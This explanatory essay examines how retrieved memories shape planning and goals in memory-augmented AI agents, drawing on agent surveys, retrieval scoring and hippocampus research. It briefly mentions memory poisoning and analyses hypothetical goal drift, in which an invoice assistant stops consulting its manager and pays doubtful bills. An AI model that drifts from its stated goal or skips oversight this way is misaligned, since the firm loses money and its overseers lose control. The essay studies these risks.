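# How retrieved memories shape planning and goals in memory-augmented AI agents

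## How an agent with memory decides what to do

A memory-augmented AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks and keeps records of those tasks outside the model. The language model is a neural network that produces text, and in an agent some of that text takes effect as actions, such as sending an email or approving a payment. On its own, the model retains nothing from one task to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual agent as one that takes a task, finishes it and resets, so a designer who has checked the current prompt and permissions has checked most of what matters. That no longer holds once the agent has a memory store, a body of records that it can read in later tasks, because what it did in March can affect what it does in June. It is an open question whether old records change only how an agent goes about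 its task or also what it is trying to achieve.

### One record, from March to June

An office assistant agent might be told to pay a firm's valid supplier invoices on time and to ask the finance manager about anything unusual. In March, an invoice from a stationery supplier, Halden Paper, is 4% above the purchase order. The assistant asks the manager, who explains that Halden has added a freight surcharge and approves it. The assistant pays the invoice and writes a short record, "Halden invoice 4% over order, manager approved it as a freight surcharge, paid." A record like this, of one situation, what the agent did and what followed, is called an episode.

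In June, Halden sends an invoice that is 9% over. In a step called retrieval, the software searches the store, finds the March episode, and places it in the model's prompt next to the new invoice. The assistant might now pay at once, since a Halden overcharge went through before. It might ask the manager again, since 9% is much more than 4%, or look up Halden's freight rates first. The model and the instruction are the same as in March, but the prompt now includes a line of text about what happened then.

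Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes this cycle as two equations. With retrieval on a line of its own, and Du's reward signal left out, they become three:

$$c_t = R(M_t, x_t)$$

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t, c_t, g)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Here M is the store, x is the new request, and R is the retrieval rule, which selects the context c. The model π, with weights θ, assigns probabilities to possible actions given the request, the context and the stated goal g, and the agent samples an action a from them. The outcome in the world is o, and the update rule U revises the store before the next task. U usually does more than append a line. Du notes that in a well-designed system it also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. The designers may fix R and U as simple rules, let the model call them as tools, or train the model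 to manage its own store.

The equations form a loop because actions determine what enters the store and the store shapes later actions. One bad record can therefore do damage for many steps, whether it came from a mistake or from memory poisoning, the deliberate planting of false records.

Surveys treat g differently. Du gives the goal a time subscript, so it may change from step to step, while *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed system instruction. Neither notation specifies whether c can alter what the agent pursues. Formally, c and g are separate arguments, but a language model typically receives both as text in the same prompt, and nothing in the mathematics guarantees that it will treat g as an order and c only as information.

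### Weights, prompt and store

The assistant's knowledge of what an invoice is, or what freight costs usually are, is stored in the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that ordinary use does not change. The prompt holds the instruction, today's invoice and any retrieved episodes, and it guides only the present task. The memory store is separate from both. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, make the same distinctions and stress how easily an experimenter can rewrite an external store and run the system again. Anyone with access could delete the March episode, present the June invoice again and compare the results, more cleanly than is possible with a rat or a person.

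An agent with an external memory store takes longer to respond because it has to search the store first, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Memory Mechanisms of Foundation Agents in the Second Half*, a survey of 218 papers. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Remember* that a very long prompt doesn't replace the store, because it only lets more text fit into one session, while a memory system must also determine what to write down, when to revise it and how to delete it.

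Engineers classify agent memory using terms from psychology. Working memory is the prompt during a task. Episodic memory holds particular events, like the March invoice. Semantic memory holds general facts. After a few similar approvals, for example, the assistant might record that Halden adds freight surcharges and the manager approves them. Procedural memory holds reusable routines, such as a script that matches an invoice against its order. Du shows all four working together in a customer-support agent that processes returns, but adds that most current systems implement only two of them well, and that the step from episodes to general facts is especially fragile.

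In the invoice example, the general fact about Halden no longer contains the 4% figure or the name of whoever approved it. Han and colleagues warn about this loss of detail, and they also warn that stored procedures can preserve unsafe shortcuts.

### Which record comes back

By June the store may hold thousands of episodes, far more than the model can use well at once. Park and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Generative Agents*, where a language model ran the characters in a simulated town. When they asked Isabella, a café worker, what she was passionate about, the model gave a vague answer about collaborations and cleanliness if it worked from a summary of all her experiences. It gave a specific answer, about making people feel welcome and planning events, when it was given a selection of relevant memories instead.

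Their selection rule gives every record a score:

score = w₁ × recency + w₂ × importance + w₃ × relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for each game hour since the agent last retrieved the record. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when it creates the record. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the record and the current query, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces from the two texts. It is higher when the texts are closer in meaning. The program then rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1 and put as many of the top-scoring records into the prompt as would fit. Their agents also write broader reflections into the same store. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based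 memories still use this scheme.

Suppose the June invoice has arrived, the store holds three records, and the prompt has room for one. The raw values below are invented.

| Record | Hours since last retrieved | Importance | Similarity | Scaled recency | Scaled importance | Scaled relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden surcharge, approved and paid | 300 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
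| Fraudster posed as a supplier, money lost | 600 | 9 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| Cleaning firm's invoice matched its order, paid | 20 | 2 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The record in the first row has a raw recency of 0.995 to the power 300, or about 0.222. The oldest record has a raw recency of 0.049 and the newest 0.905, so the scaled value is (0.222 − 0.049) / (0.905 − 0.049), or 0.20. Importance scales to (4 − 2) / (9 − 2), or 0.29. The record's similarity is the highest of the three, so it scales to 1.

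With equal weights, the assistant sees the Halden approval, a precedent for paying. Doubling the weight on importance puts the fraud record first, 2.23 to 1.77, so the assistant reads about a costly mistake just before it decides. The fraud record overtakes the approval at an importance weight of about 1.36. Doubling the weight on recency puts the cleaning invoice first with 2.00, though it doesn't help with the decision. The stated goal and the model are the same in all three cases. Adjusting these weights can therefore decide whether the firm pays a doubtful bill, even though the designer may think of it as tuning a search engine.

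Because of the rescaling, records that have nothing to do with the task can affect what the assistant sees. For example, a fourth record about a coffee machine repair, last retrieved 300 hours ago, with importance 2 and similarity 0.25, would score only 0.20. But it would extend the similarity scale downwards, raising the fraud record to 1.62 and the cleaning invoice to 1.50. The Halden record would stay at 1.49 and drop from first place to third.

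Retrieving a record also makes it more likely to be retrieved again, because recency is measured from the last retrieval. A record that the assistant has just read will have a raw recency of 0.89 a day later, compared with 0.22 for the Halden record before it was retrieved. At this decay rate, recency halves about every six days. That may suit agents in a simulated town, but for an assistant that works for months, an episode that goes unread for a few weeks gets almost no help from recency.

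The most similar record is not always the most useful one. In Du's example, a user asks why "that" crashed, and the agent needs the log from two sessions ago, which may share almost no words with the question.

### Stated, effective and instrumental goals

An agent's stated goal is the objective it is given from outside. For the assistant, this is its instruction, while in other systems it is a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues only because it serves a further goal. For example, the assistant seeks the manager's approval in order to pay the right bills. The effective goal is the objective that best explains what the agent does, which may differ from the stated goal.

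Suppose that by September the assistant pays every Halden overcharge without asking. This has at least two possible explanations, and the payment log could look identical under both. The assistant may still be trying to pay only valid invoices, but the accumulated approvals have led it to treat any Halden surcharge as valid. In that case its goal is unchanged and its belief is mistaken. Alternatively, its conduct may now better fit a different objective, such as clearing the queue with as few questions as possible. That would be goal drift, the movement of an effective goal away from the stated one.

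Luo and colleagues observe that language-model agents often choose steps that make sense locally but lead away from the overall objective, and that a memory store can counter this drift by keeping the objective explicit. Ordinary logs may not show whether a particular store helps or harms. Finding out takes an intervention, and psychologists developed a good one in experiments on rats.

### Outcome devaluation

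A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food and knows that pressing brings it. Or the sight of the lever may trigger pressing directly, because pressing it has produced food before. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to separate the two. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food whether they pressed or not. Then they taught half the rats an aversion to the food they had pressed for, and the other half an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) write in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that Adams and Dickinson created the aversion by following the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.

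Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it now produced nothing. Rats with an aversion to the food the lever used to produce pressed less than rats with an aversion to a different food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so illness itself cannot explain the difference. If pressing had still produced pellets, a rat could have learned during the test that the lever now led to something nasty. Without them, it had to combine what it already knew about the lever with what it had since learned about the food.

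This procedure is called outcome devaluation. It distinguishes animals that are working for an outcome, which stop when the outcome becomes worthless, from animals acting out of habit, which carry on. Dickinson later concluded that the same activity can be goal-directed or habitual, depending on the training. He argued that extended training tends to produce habits because a well-practised animal no longer experiences much connection between how hard it works and what it gets.

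Whether a choice becomes habitual depends on more than the amount of practice. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, gave rats 15 sessions on two levers. Rats rewarded about every 15 seconds kept pressing for the devalued food, while rats on a 90-second schedule pressed less for it. When the experimenters changed the session lengths so that the 15-second group earned far fewer rewards in total, both groups pressed less for the devalued food.

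A rat that keeps pressing may also not have learned yet that it now dislikes the reward. In experiments that Balleine and colleagues review, rats that had fallen ill once after sucrose kept pressing until they had tasted it again and found it unpleasant. Robert Rescorla's experiments in the 1990s found that pressing dropped even without a second taste, and Balleine and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to how close an action is to the reward. Their own rats had to perform two actions in sequence to get sucrose. After the illness, the rats immediately performed the second action less, but they performed the first less only if they had tasted the sucrose again.

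The test applies fairly directly to the invoice assistant. Suppose its store holds forty episodes in which it paid Halden within five days and earned a 2% discount. Halden ends the discount, the assistant receives the notice, and a new invoice arrives, due in a month. If the assistant stops paying early, early payment was only a means to the discount. If it still pays early, either the old episodes are driving the behaviour regardless of its result, as in a habit, or the assistant now pursues early payment for its own sake. Devaluation alone cannot distinguish these two explanations. The result from the rats that needed a second taste also suggests first asking the assistant whether the discount still applies. If it answers incorrectly, we cannot infer anything about its goals from the fact that it pays early.

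### Why engineers say "episodic"

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobe, records new events quickly, often after a single exposure, while the surrounding cortex builds up general knowledge slowly. On one influential theory, summarised in *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs* (2026), the hippocampus keeps only a compact index to the cortical activity that an experience produced, and recall uses the index to bring that activity back. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's weights to the cortex and its external store to the hippocampus. Ding and colleagues trace the term "episodic" from Endel Tulving's 1972 distinction between memory for events and memory for facts, through older AI programs such as Soar, to language-model agents. *Position* (Pink, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists five properties that engineers want from episodic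 memory: it lasts, the agent can reason about it explicitly, one exposure is enough to form it, each memory concerns a particular occurrence, and it keeps the context of when and why. Pink, Wu and colleagues judge that plain retrieval from a text database clearly has only the first two. Salehjahromi and colleagues object to calling any component an artificial hippocampus merely because it takes part in retrieval. The invoice store supports their objection, because it contains the text of the March record itself, with no index to a past state of the model. In June the agent gets that text back, whereas a person would reconstruct the event.

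Researchers in separate traditions, who have seldom debated one another directly, have developed three views of what such a record does for the agent that retrieves it. In the first, memory supplies material for imagining futures, so the assistant could combine the Halden surcharge with the fraud episode to form a plan that neither record contains. In the second, memory supplies precedents, so the assistant pays in June because it paid in March. In the third, memory helps set the goals themselves, so after enough approved surcharges the assistant is no longer trying to do exactly what it was instructed to do.

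## The view that memory supplies material for imagined futures

In 2007, the psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, which holds that people store events in a form they can later take apart. Someone planning a dinner can combine the table from one remembered evening with the guests from another to picture an evening that has never happened. In *Constructive episodic simulation of the future and the past*, Addis, Pan and colleagues (2009) restate this as the claim that episodic memory supplies details, which the brain flexibly recombines into a coherent new event. They expect the hippocampus to do much of the recombining because it links the separate elements of an experience.

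Recombination means building a new plan or imagined event from parts of several episodes. For example, if the invoice assistant has retrieved both the surcharge and fraud episodes, it might plan to phone Halden on the number in the firm's own files before paying.

Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*, go further and argue that supplying such material is the main function of episodic memory. They use this to explain why memory is so unreliable, since a system that stores events as separate pieces for reuse will sometimes join the wrong pieces when a person is only trying to remember. An agent retrieves its records as text, so any recombining has to happen in the model after retrieval.

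The hypothesis doesn't explain why a person would want the imagined dinner. The goal comes from somewhere else and directs the construction, so someone hoping to make peace with a sister will search memory for different evenings than someone hoping to impress a client. In *The Future of Memory*, Schacter, Addis and colleagues (2012) describe the brain's memory network joining with other networks to produce goal-directed imagining. Pendleton and Clayton suggest that the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, links an imagined event to a person's own goals. If agents work similarly, changing an agent's memory store will change which plans it can think of and how well it foresees their results, but not which results it counts as good.

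### Five men and a tropical beach

If imagining depends on memory, people who lose their memories should be bad at imagining. Doctors had hints of this long before anyone tested it. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, recount that in 1992 a researcher asked the patient H.M. what he would do tomorrow. H.M., whose memory had failed after surgery for epilepsy removed much of his hippocampus, answered "whatever is beneficial". This is only one remark from one patient, but it is roughly what the hypothesis would predict from someone who had a general wish to do well but no remembered days to help him imagine the next one in detail.

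Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, ran the first systematic test. They recruited five men with amnesia and damage to both hippocampi, and ten healthy men matched to them for age, education and verbal IQ. Each man heard ten short prompts and had to respond to each by describing something new rather than a memory. Seven prompts described ordinary settings, such as a tropical beach, a pub or a museum, and three asked for a possible event in his own future, such as something he might do next weekend. A card on the desk showed the prompt throughout, so a patient couldn't fail just by forgetting it.

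Hassabis and colleagues scored how richly each man imagined the scene, on a scale from 0 to 60. The score combined a count of details, the man's own ratings, a measure of how well the scene held together in space, and a scorer's overall judgement. The patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy men 45.1. On the measure of spatial coherence, which runs from −6 to +6, the patients averaged 0.1 and the healthy men 3.7. Patients tended to choose descriptions such as "it was a collection of separate images". But they rated the task as no harder than the healthy men did, and felt just as present in the scenes.

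One weakness is that the main scorer knew which men were patients. A second scorer, who did not know, rescored the descriptions given by one patient and one healthy man, and the scores were similar to the main scorer's.

A patient could do badly at imagining scenes because he has no remembered details to use, or because he can't put the details together. Hassabis and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving one patient photographs of suitable objects, a sound and a smell before he began imagining. His scores did not improve. He was only one patient, but Mullally and Maguire add that such patients can vividly imagine a single object, and that seven more patients have since had trouble with whole scenes. They seem to struggle mostly with assembling the details. This is compatible with Schacter and Addis's hypothesis, in which the hippocampus also joins details.

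### Remembering and imagining in the scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. In 2007 two research groups used it to compare people remembering real events with people imagining future ones. Schacter and colleagues report that both activities engaged mostly the same regions, including the hippocampus, the medial prefrontal cortex and areas towards the back of the brain. These regions largely coincide with the default network, which is active when people lie in a scanner without a task.

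The overlap could have a simpler explanation, though. A person asked to imagine a future event involving a table might recall spilling coffee on the kitchen table last week and picture it happening again. Addis and colleagues call this recasting. The person would be using memory as a precedent, which would produce the same brain activity in both conditions without any recombination.

In their 2009 experiment, they tried to prevent this by choosing the details that volunteers had to combine. Each volunteer first listed 170 events from the past five years and named a person, a place and an object from each. At least four days later, in the scanner, the volunteers saw a person, a place and an object taken from two or three different events, and had 24 seconds to imagine them together in one new event. In twenty trials they imagined an event in the next five years, and in another twenty they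 imagined one that could have happened in the past five years but had not. In twenty more they recalled the original events, and in the last twenty they put three objects in order of size, as a comparison.

The shared network was still active in the eighteen volunteers studied by Addis and colleagues, even though they could no longer follow the instructions by recasting a single memory. One part of the network, including the front of the hippocampus, was more active during imagining than during remembering, and it made little difference whether the imagined event was set in the future or the past. Another part, including visual areas at the back of the brain, was more active during remembering. This fits the volunteers' ratings for detail, which were 4.12 out of 5 for real memories, 3.91 for imagined futures and 3.81 for imagined pasts.

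Earlier experimenters probably mistook some signs of imagining in general for signs of thinking about the future. Schacter and colleagues still think time matters, and cite patients with Parkinson's disease who imagined timeless scenes normally but had trouble with future ones.

Even with this design, volunteers may have recast some memories as imagined events. They rated how closely each imagined event resembled something they had lived through, from 1 (nothing similar had ever happened) to 5 (this exact event had happened). Imagined futures averaged 2.73 and imagined pasts 3.10, so the events were not purely invented.

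If the hippocampus joins pieces of memory into imagined events, it should be less active when a person imagines the same event again. In *Re-Imagining the Future* (van Mulukom, Schacter and colleagues, 2013), 20 people imagined 60 recombined future events three times each, about a minute and a half apart. The time they needed to bring an event to mind fell from 4.4 seconds to 2.8 and then 2.6, and their ratings of detail rose. Activity at the front of the right hippocampus declined with each repetition, while the size-ordering task produced no such decline.

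That result supports recombination, but it would also make sense if the hippocampus were storing the imagined event. *Memories of the Future* (Szpunar, Addis and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the hippocampus was more active while people built imagined events they later remembered than while they built ones they forgot. Less activity on the third repetition could mean that there was less left to build, less left to store, or both.

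People remember what they have imagined, and Szpunar and colleagues argue that they need to, because a plan is little use if it is forgotten before it is needed. They report that people can usually tell these memories from memories of real events, partly because the memories keep traces of the mental work of imagining. A text store has no such traces unless the software adds a label. If the invoice assistant saves its plan to phone Halden and retrieves the line a month later, the model could easily treat it as a record of a call that somebody made.

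These experiments provide much less evidence about goals. The experimenters chose the elements and asked volunteers only to imagine a plausible event. The volunteers did not have to want anything or choose between two imagined futures, so the claim that goals direct the construction from outside is mostly an assumption of the theory.

### Details or scenes

Hassabis and Eleanor Maguire drew a different conclusion from the beach experiment. According to their scene construction theory, the hippocampus builds coherent spatial scenes, which need not belong to any particular time. Remembering a party, imagining a holiday and finding the way home all require such scenes, so damage to the hippocampus impairs all three. Mullally and Maguire quote one patient with such damage who said, "There is no scene in front of me here."

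The two theories share many predictions, including that remembering and imagining activate the same brain regions and that hippocampal damage impairs imagination. But under constructive episodic simulation, imagination draws on memories of events, while under scene construction, remembering and imagining both draw on a separate ability to build scenes. If scene construction is correct, a person could in principle lose nearly every memory of past events and still imagine perfectly well, as long as the ability to build scenes survived.

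Mullally and Maguire think scene construction is the better theory because patients with hippocampal damage also get lost, which a theory about remembered details doesn't explain. Maguire helped create scene construction theory, so this comparison comes from one side of the dispute. Schacter and Addis were trying to explain activity across a whole network of brain regions, not navigation.

One of the five men in the beach experiment, known as P01, imagined scenes as richly as the best of the healthy men, even though he had lost almost half the volume of the hippocampus on both sides and had virtually no reliable memories of his own past. The other four therefore did worse than the patients' average of 27.5 suggests. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) then reported a second such patient, Jon, who took the same test. His hippocampus had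 been about half the normal size since early childhood, after breathing problems that followed a very premature birth. He grew up with poor memory for daily events but good general knowledge and an IQ of 114.

| Measure | Five patients (2007) | Jon | Ten healthy men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall richness, 0 to 60 | 27.54 | 42.80 | 45.06 |
| Spatial details, 0 to 7 | 2.38 | 5.30 | 5.28 |
| Sensory details, 0 to 7 | 4.12 | 4.00 | 5.64 |
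| Spatial coherence, −6 to +6 | 0.10 | 3.10 | 3.68 |

Jon did about as well as the healthy men on everything except sensory details, where he scored like the impaired patients. He said he had to work at picturing a scene, starting from one point and filling in the rest, and that he rarely bothered in daily life. P01 said that scenes came to him at once. Maguire and colleagues concluded that the two men may have reached similar scores in different ways.

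Defenders of scene construction reply that enough of the hippocampus survived in both men to build scenes. This reply may be hard to disprove, because any patient's success could be attributed to having enough healthy tissue. But it did lead to a test in which researchers scanned P01 while he constructed scenes. Mullally and Maguire report that activity increased in what was left of his right hippocampus.

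P01's surviving tissue supports the scene construction account more than it supports Schacter and Addis's. It may explain how he could assemble a scene, but he still had almost no episodes from which to take the details. He had plenty of general knowledge and probably drew on that instead. Hassabis and colleagues themselves cite him as evidence that people can imagine new experiences without being able to recall old ones.

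Other cases are harder to interpret. *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions* lists several groups of patients who imagined personal experiences in normal detail despite hippocampal damage, and raises the possibility that those who fail do so because they have lost old memories. Mullally and Maguire object that the patients in one of the supporting studies had only mild memory problems and were not really amnesic. Studies also disagree about whether a patient called HC has impaired imagination. Kwan, Carson and colleagues (2010), in *Deficits in past remembering extend to future imagining in a case of developmental amnesia*, found that she does, whereas *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports that she does not.

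Imagining the future clearly draws on general knowledge too. Pendleton and Clayton describe people with semantic dementia, who lose their knowledge of facts and concepts but still remember recent events fairly well. When asked to imagine the future, they describe fragmented and implausible events. They remember details of real occasions but no longer know what a birthday party, for example, normally involves.

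A language-model agent without a memory store is in some ways like P01. It can produce a fluent, sensible plan for handling an overcharge from general knowledge alone. The beach experiment scored imagined weekends on richness and coherence, not on whether they could actually take place. The assistant, however, needs a plan that can work in practice, which depends on details found only in the store, such as this manager's approval of this supplier's surcharge in March. So episodes may well be necessary for imagining the future that is likely to happen, even if they are not necessary for imagining a future at all.

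### Gain and need

An agent with thousands of episodes can't recombine all of them, and neither hypothesis gives a rule for choosing which ones to use. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, provides one. These programs estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward expected to follow it, and correct the estimate as results come in.

Learning only from real results is slow. *Memory consolidation from a reinforcement learning perspective* (Lee and Jung, 2025) describes an early remedy called Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1991. A Dyna agent uses its experience to build a model of its surroundings. Between real actions, it runs simulated steps through the model and updates its value estimates as if those steps had really happened.

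Brains may do something comparable. As a rat runs through a maze, particular cells in its hippocampus fire at particular places. Later, when the rat rests, the same cells fire in sequence, tracing a path in a fraction of the time it took to run. Some of these sequences, known as replay, join stretches of the maze that the rat has never run one after the other. This is about as close as anyone has come to observing recombination in single cells.

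Lee and Jung propose that CA3, a region of the hippocampus, generates both old and new sequences, and that neighbouring CA1 strengthens the ones that lead to reward. CA3 cells are densely connected to one another, so activity spreads easily among them. CA1 cells carry strong signals about value, and switching off CA1 impairs animals' ability to learn values, while switching off CA3 does not. They acknowledge that researchers do not yet fully understand how value affects CA1 during replay.

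Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, make the choice of memories precise. Suppose an agent has time to replay just one stored step, which consists of a situation, the action taken, the reward that followed and the next situation. They calculate how much extra reward the agent can expect from replaying it:

value of replaying a step = gain × need

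Gain is how much better the agent would do in that situation as a result of the replay. Need is how often it can expect to be in that situation, with later visits counting for less. In symbols:

$$\text{Gain}(s) = \sum_a \left[\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\right] Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)$$

$$\text{Need}(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \, P(s_{t+i} = s)$$

In these formulas, s is the situation and a is an action. The two πs are the probabilities of choosing each action before and after the replay, and Q is the action's estimated value after the replay updates it. P is the probability of being in situation s after i more steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later visits.

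A hypothetical rat always turns left at one junction, for food it values at 2. It has a stored step from which it could work out that turning right leads to food worth 6. Replaying that step would make it turn right from now on, so the gain is 6 − 2 = 4. If its need for the junction is 0.5, the replay is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2. For a second junction, in a distant corner of the maze, the gain from a replay is 10 but the need is only 0.1, so the replay is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1. The rat should do the replay for the nearer junction first, even though the gain there is smaller.

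A replay that leaves behaviour unchanged has no gain. If the rat already turned right at the first junction, replaying that step would have no value, however often the rat passed through the junction.

The two quantities can explain why replay sometimes runs forward and sometimes backward. Before a rat sets off, need is greatest for the places just ahead, so the best sequence starts at the rat and moves forward. After the rat finds unexpected food, the largest gain is at the step just before the food. Once the rat has updated that step, the one before it has the largest gain, and so on back along the path. Both patterns appeared in Mattar and Daw's simulations, and larger rewards produced more backward replay, as experimenters had found in real rats. Experiments disagree on whether a replayed path predicts where the rat goes next.

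The agent can calculate the gain exactly only if it already knows what the replay would teach it. Mattar and Daw propose the product of gain and need as a standard for ideal replay and leave open how a brain might approximate it.

The formula is also useful for judging retrieval in AI agents. In Park and colleagues' scoring rule, relevance is a little like need, since both are higher for records that bear on what the agent is about to face, but the rule doesn't measure gain. Suppose the assistant already pays small Halden surcharges without difficulty. A fortieth record of such a payment would closely match the new invoice but wouldn't change how the assistant handles it. A less similar record about a supplier's false bank details might prevent an expensive mistake.

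### Where the reward comes from

In its simplest form, replaying a step updates the value of an action like this:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_b Q(s', b)$$

The reward r is part of the stored step, s′ is the situation that came next, and b ranges over the actions available there. Replay can spread the effects of r back through the maze, which can change what the rat does at every junction. But the theory takes r as given and has no term for deciding whether food should count as a reward.

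Suppose the food on the right of the first junction makes the rat ill, and the food's value drops from 6 to 1. If the rat uses the new value, replaying the first junction will no longer lead it to turn right, so the gain from that replay falls to 0 and the distant junction becomes the better one to replay. The change in what the rat wants has altered which of its memories of the maze are worth using, even though the memories themselves are the same.

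If the rat replays the episode with the old reward value stored in it, it will go right, towards food it no longer wants. It would appear to fail a devaluation test, though its only error would be using an outdated value for the food. The invoice assistant could make the same mistake after Halden ends its discount if it plans with the rewards in its old records.

The value signals that Lee and Jung describe are consistent with this view. A signal in CA1 that marks a path as valuable estimates future reward, and that estimate depends on what the animal finds rewarding. On their account, memory helps the animal work out the best strategy, but it does so using rewards the animal has already encountered.

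### Routes that nobody has travelled

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, built an agent that makes new routes out of old experience. A replay buffer is the list of past experiences that a reinforcement-learning program keeps for training. Agents usually used the buffer only during training, but theirs also used it as a map when acting.

The agent learned to travel between places by receiving a penalty of 1 for each step it took before arriving, so the value it learned for any pair of places was an estimate of the distance between them, with a minus sign. These estimates were accurate for nearby places but poor for distant ones. To reach a distant target, the agent treated past observations in the buffer as points on a graph and connected pairs it judged to be close. A standard search algorithm then found the shortest path through the graph, and the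 agent followed it from point to point.

If the agent had once gone from the kitchen through the hall to the bedroom, and another time from the study through the hall to the garage, it could get from the kitchen to the garage by following the first trip as far as the hall and the second trip from there. With this method, the agent reached targets more than a hundred steps away in simulated houses, using only camera images.

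The method fails badly if the agent underestimates even one distance. Because the search favors short paths, it will use a false shortcut, such as one between two similar-looking rooms at opposite ends of the house. Eysenbach and colleagues trained several distance estimators and combined their answers to reduce this risk. Similarly, if the assistant in the invoice example treats two different suppliers as the same one, it can combine two accurate records into a bad plan.

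The user sets the target by giving the agent an image of the place to reach. A new image produces a different route through the same graph, with no retraining. Adding or deleting observations can improve the route, worsen it, or leave the agent without one, but it doesn't change the target. The designers built in the separation between plans and ends that the first view assumes.

Emmons, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Graphical Memory for Robust Planning*, merged observations that were interchangeable for planning, which left a smaller graph with fewer false shortcuts. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, used no graph. Their program, Dreamer, trains a neural network to predict what will happen next, then practises on imagined sequences that begin from stored experiences. It learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft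 without human examples. Dreamer also learns to predict its reward, but the game supplies the rewards it learns from.

*LM-Nav* (Shah, Osiński and colleagues, 2022) applied graph search to a real outdoor robot and let people direct it in ordinary language. The graph came from images the robot had recorded on earlier drives. A language model picked the landmarks out of a typed instruction, a second model matched them to the images, and the search found a route that passed them in order. Given a new instruction, the robot could use the same stored images to go somewhere else.

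## The view that agents repeat what worked before

LM-Nav had to search a graph of old images before the robot could set off. An agent that has been in similar situations before can skip the search by looking up the returns that followed its past actions and repeating the action with the best return. This method is called episodic control. A return is the total reward that came after an action, usually with later rewards counting for less.

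In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007), Lengyel and Dayan argued that a brain might repeat what worked before because a general picture of its environment is hard to use, especially when there isn't much experience behind it yet. The drawback is that repeating one success leaves out much of what an agent has experienced. If an agent has run a maze ten times, copying the best run ignores most of what the other nine could teach, while a general picture of the maze could draw on all ten.

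### Planning on thin evidence

A planner learns where each action tends to lead and then searches ahead through possible sequences of actions. If every situation offers four actions and each action can lead to any of three new situations, there are 12 branches to consider after one step, 144 after two and nearly 250,000 after five. No animal can hold them all in mind, so it has to ignore some branches or guess at them, and its estimates contain errors as a result. Lengyel and Dayan treated these errors as random noise added to the value of each action.

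They tested the idea in simulated decision trees, two steps deep, with rewards only at the ends. Whenever their simple episodic controller received a larger reward than expected, it stored the sequence of situations and actions that led there. Whenever it later reached a situation in a stored sequence, it followed that sequence, or the one with the largest reward if several were available.

After only a few samples of each action, this controller earned more reward than the noisy planner but less than an error-free planner. Its advantage over the noisy planner lasted longer when each action could lead to more places. But it hardly improved with more experience, because it kept repeating sequences that had been only good enough.

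Noise does most harm early on because an inexperienced planner estimates little difference between its options. Suppose the left branch is really worth 4 more than the right. After a couple of visits, a careful planner might estimate the difference at only 0.4, since so few visits are weak evidence. If noise with a standard deviation of 2 then affects each branch's estimate, the planner will choose the wrong branch about 44% of the time. Once experience has raised the estimated difference to 4, the same noise will lead it to the wrong branch only about 8% of the time. The episodic controller avoids this noise because it doesn't do this calculation.

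Lengyel and Dayan set the amount of noise by hand, and they acknowledge that more noise keeps the episodic controller ahead for longer. They justify this by arguing that in complicated environments even very small errors nearly ruin a planner's performance. They did not simulate a habitual learner, which stores a running estimate of each action's value. They relied on earlier work for the claim that such a learner does even worse at the start, because it bases its estimates partly on others that are still unreliable.

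In a 2017 review, Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw extended the argument to situations that never recur exactly. An agent can still judge an action in such a situation by averaging the outcomes of the most similar episodes it remembers, which takes much less data than learning a general rule.

The evidence from brains and behaviour is suggestive at best. Lengyel and Dayan cite experiments in which control of behaviour passes from the hippocampus to the striatum, a region involved in habits, as training goes on, but they say nobody had checked whether a planning phase comes in between. Lee and Jung report that switching off CA1, the part of the hippocampus with strong value signals, did not affect how animals chose between actions whose values they already knew. If those animals were looking up episodes in CA1 to choose, their choices should have got worse. Perhaps habit had taken over by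 then, as Lengyel and Dayan would expect after enough training.

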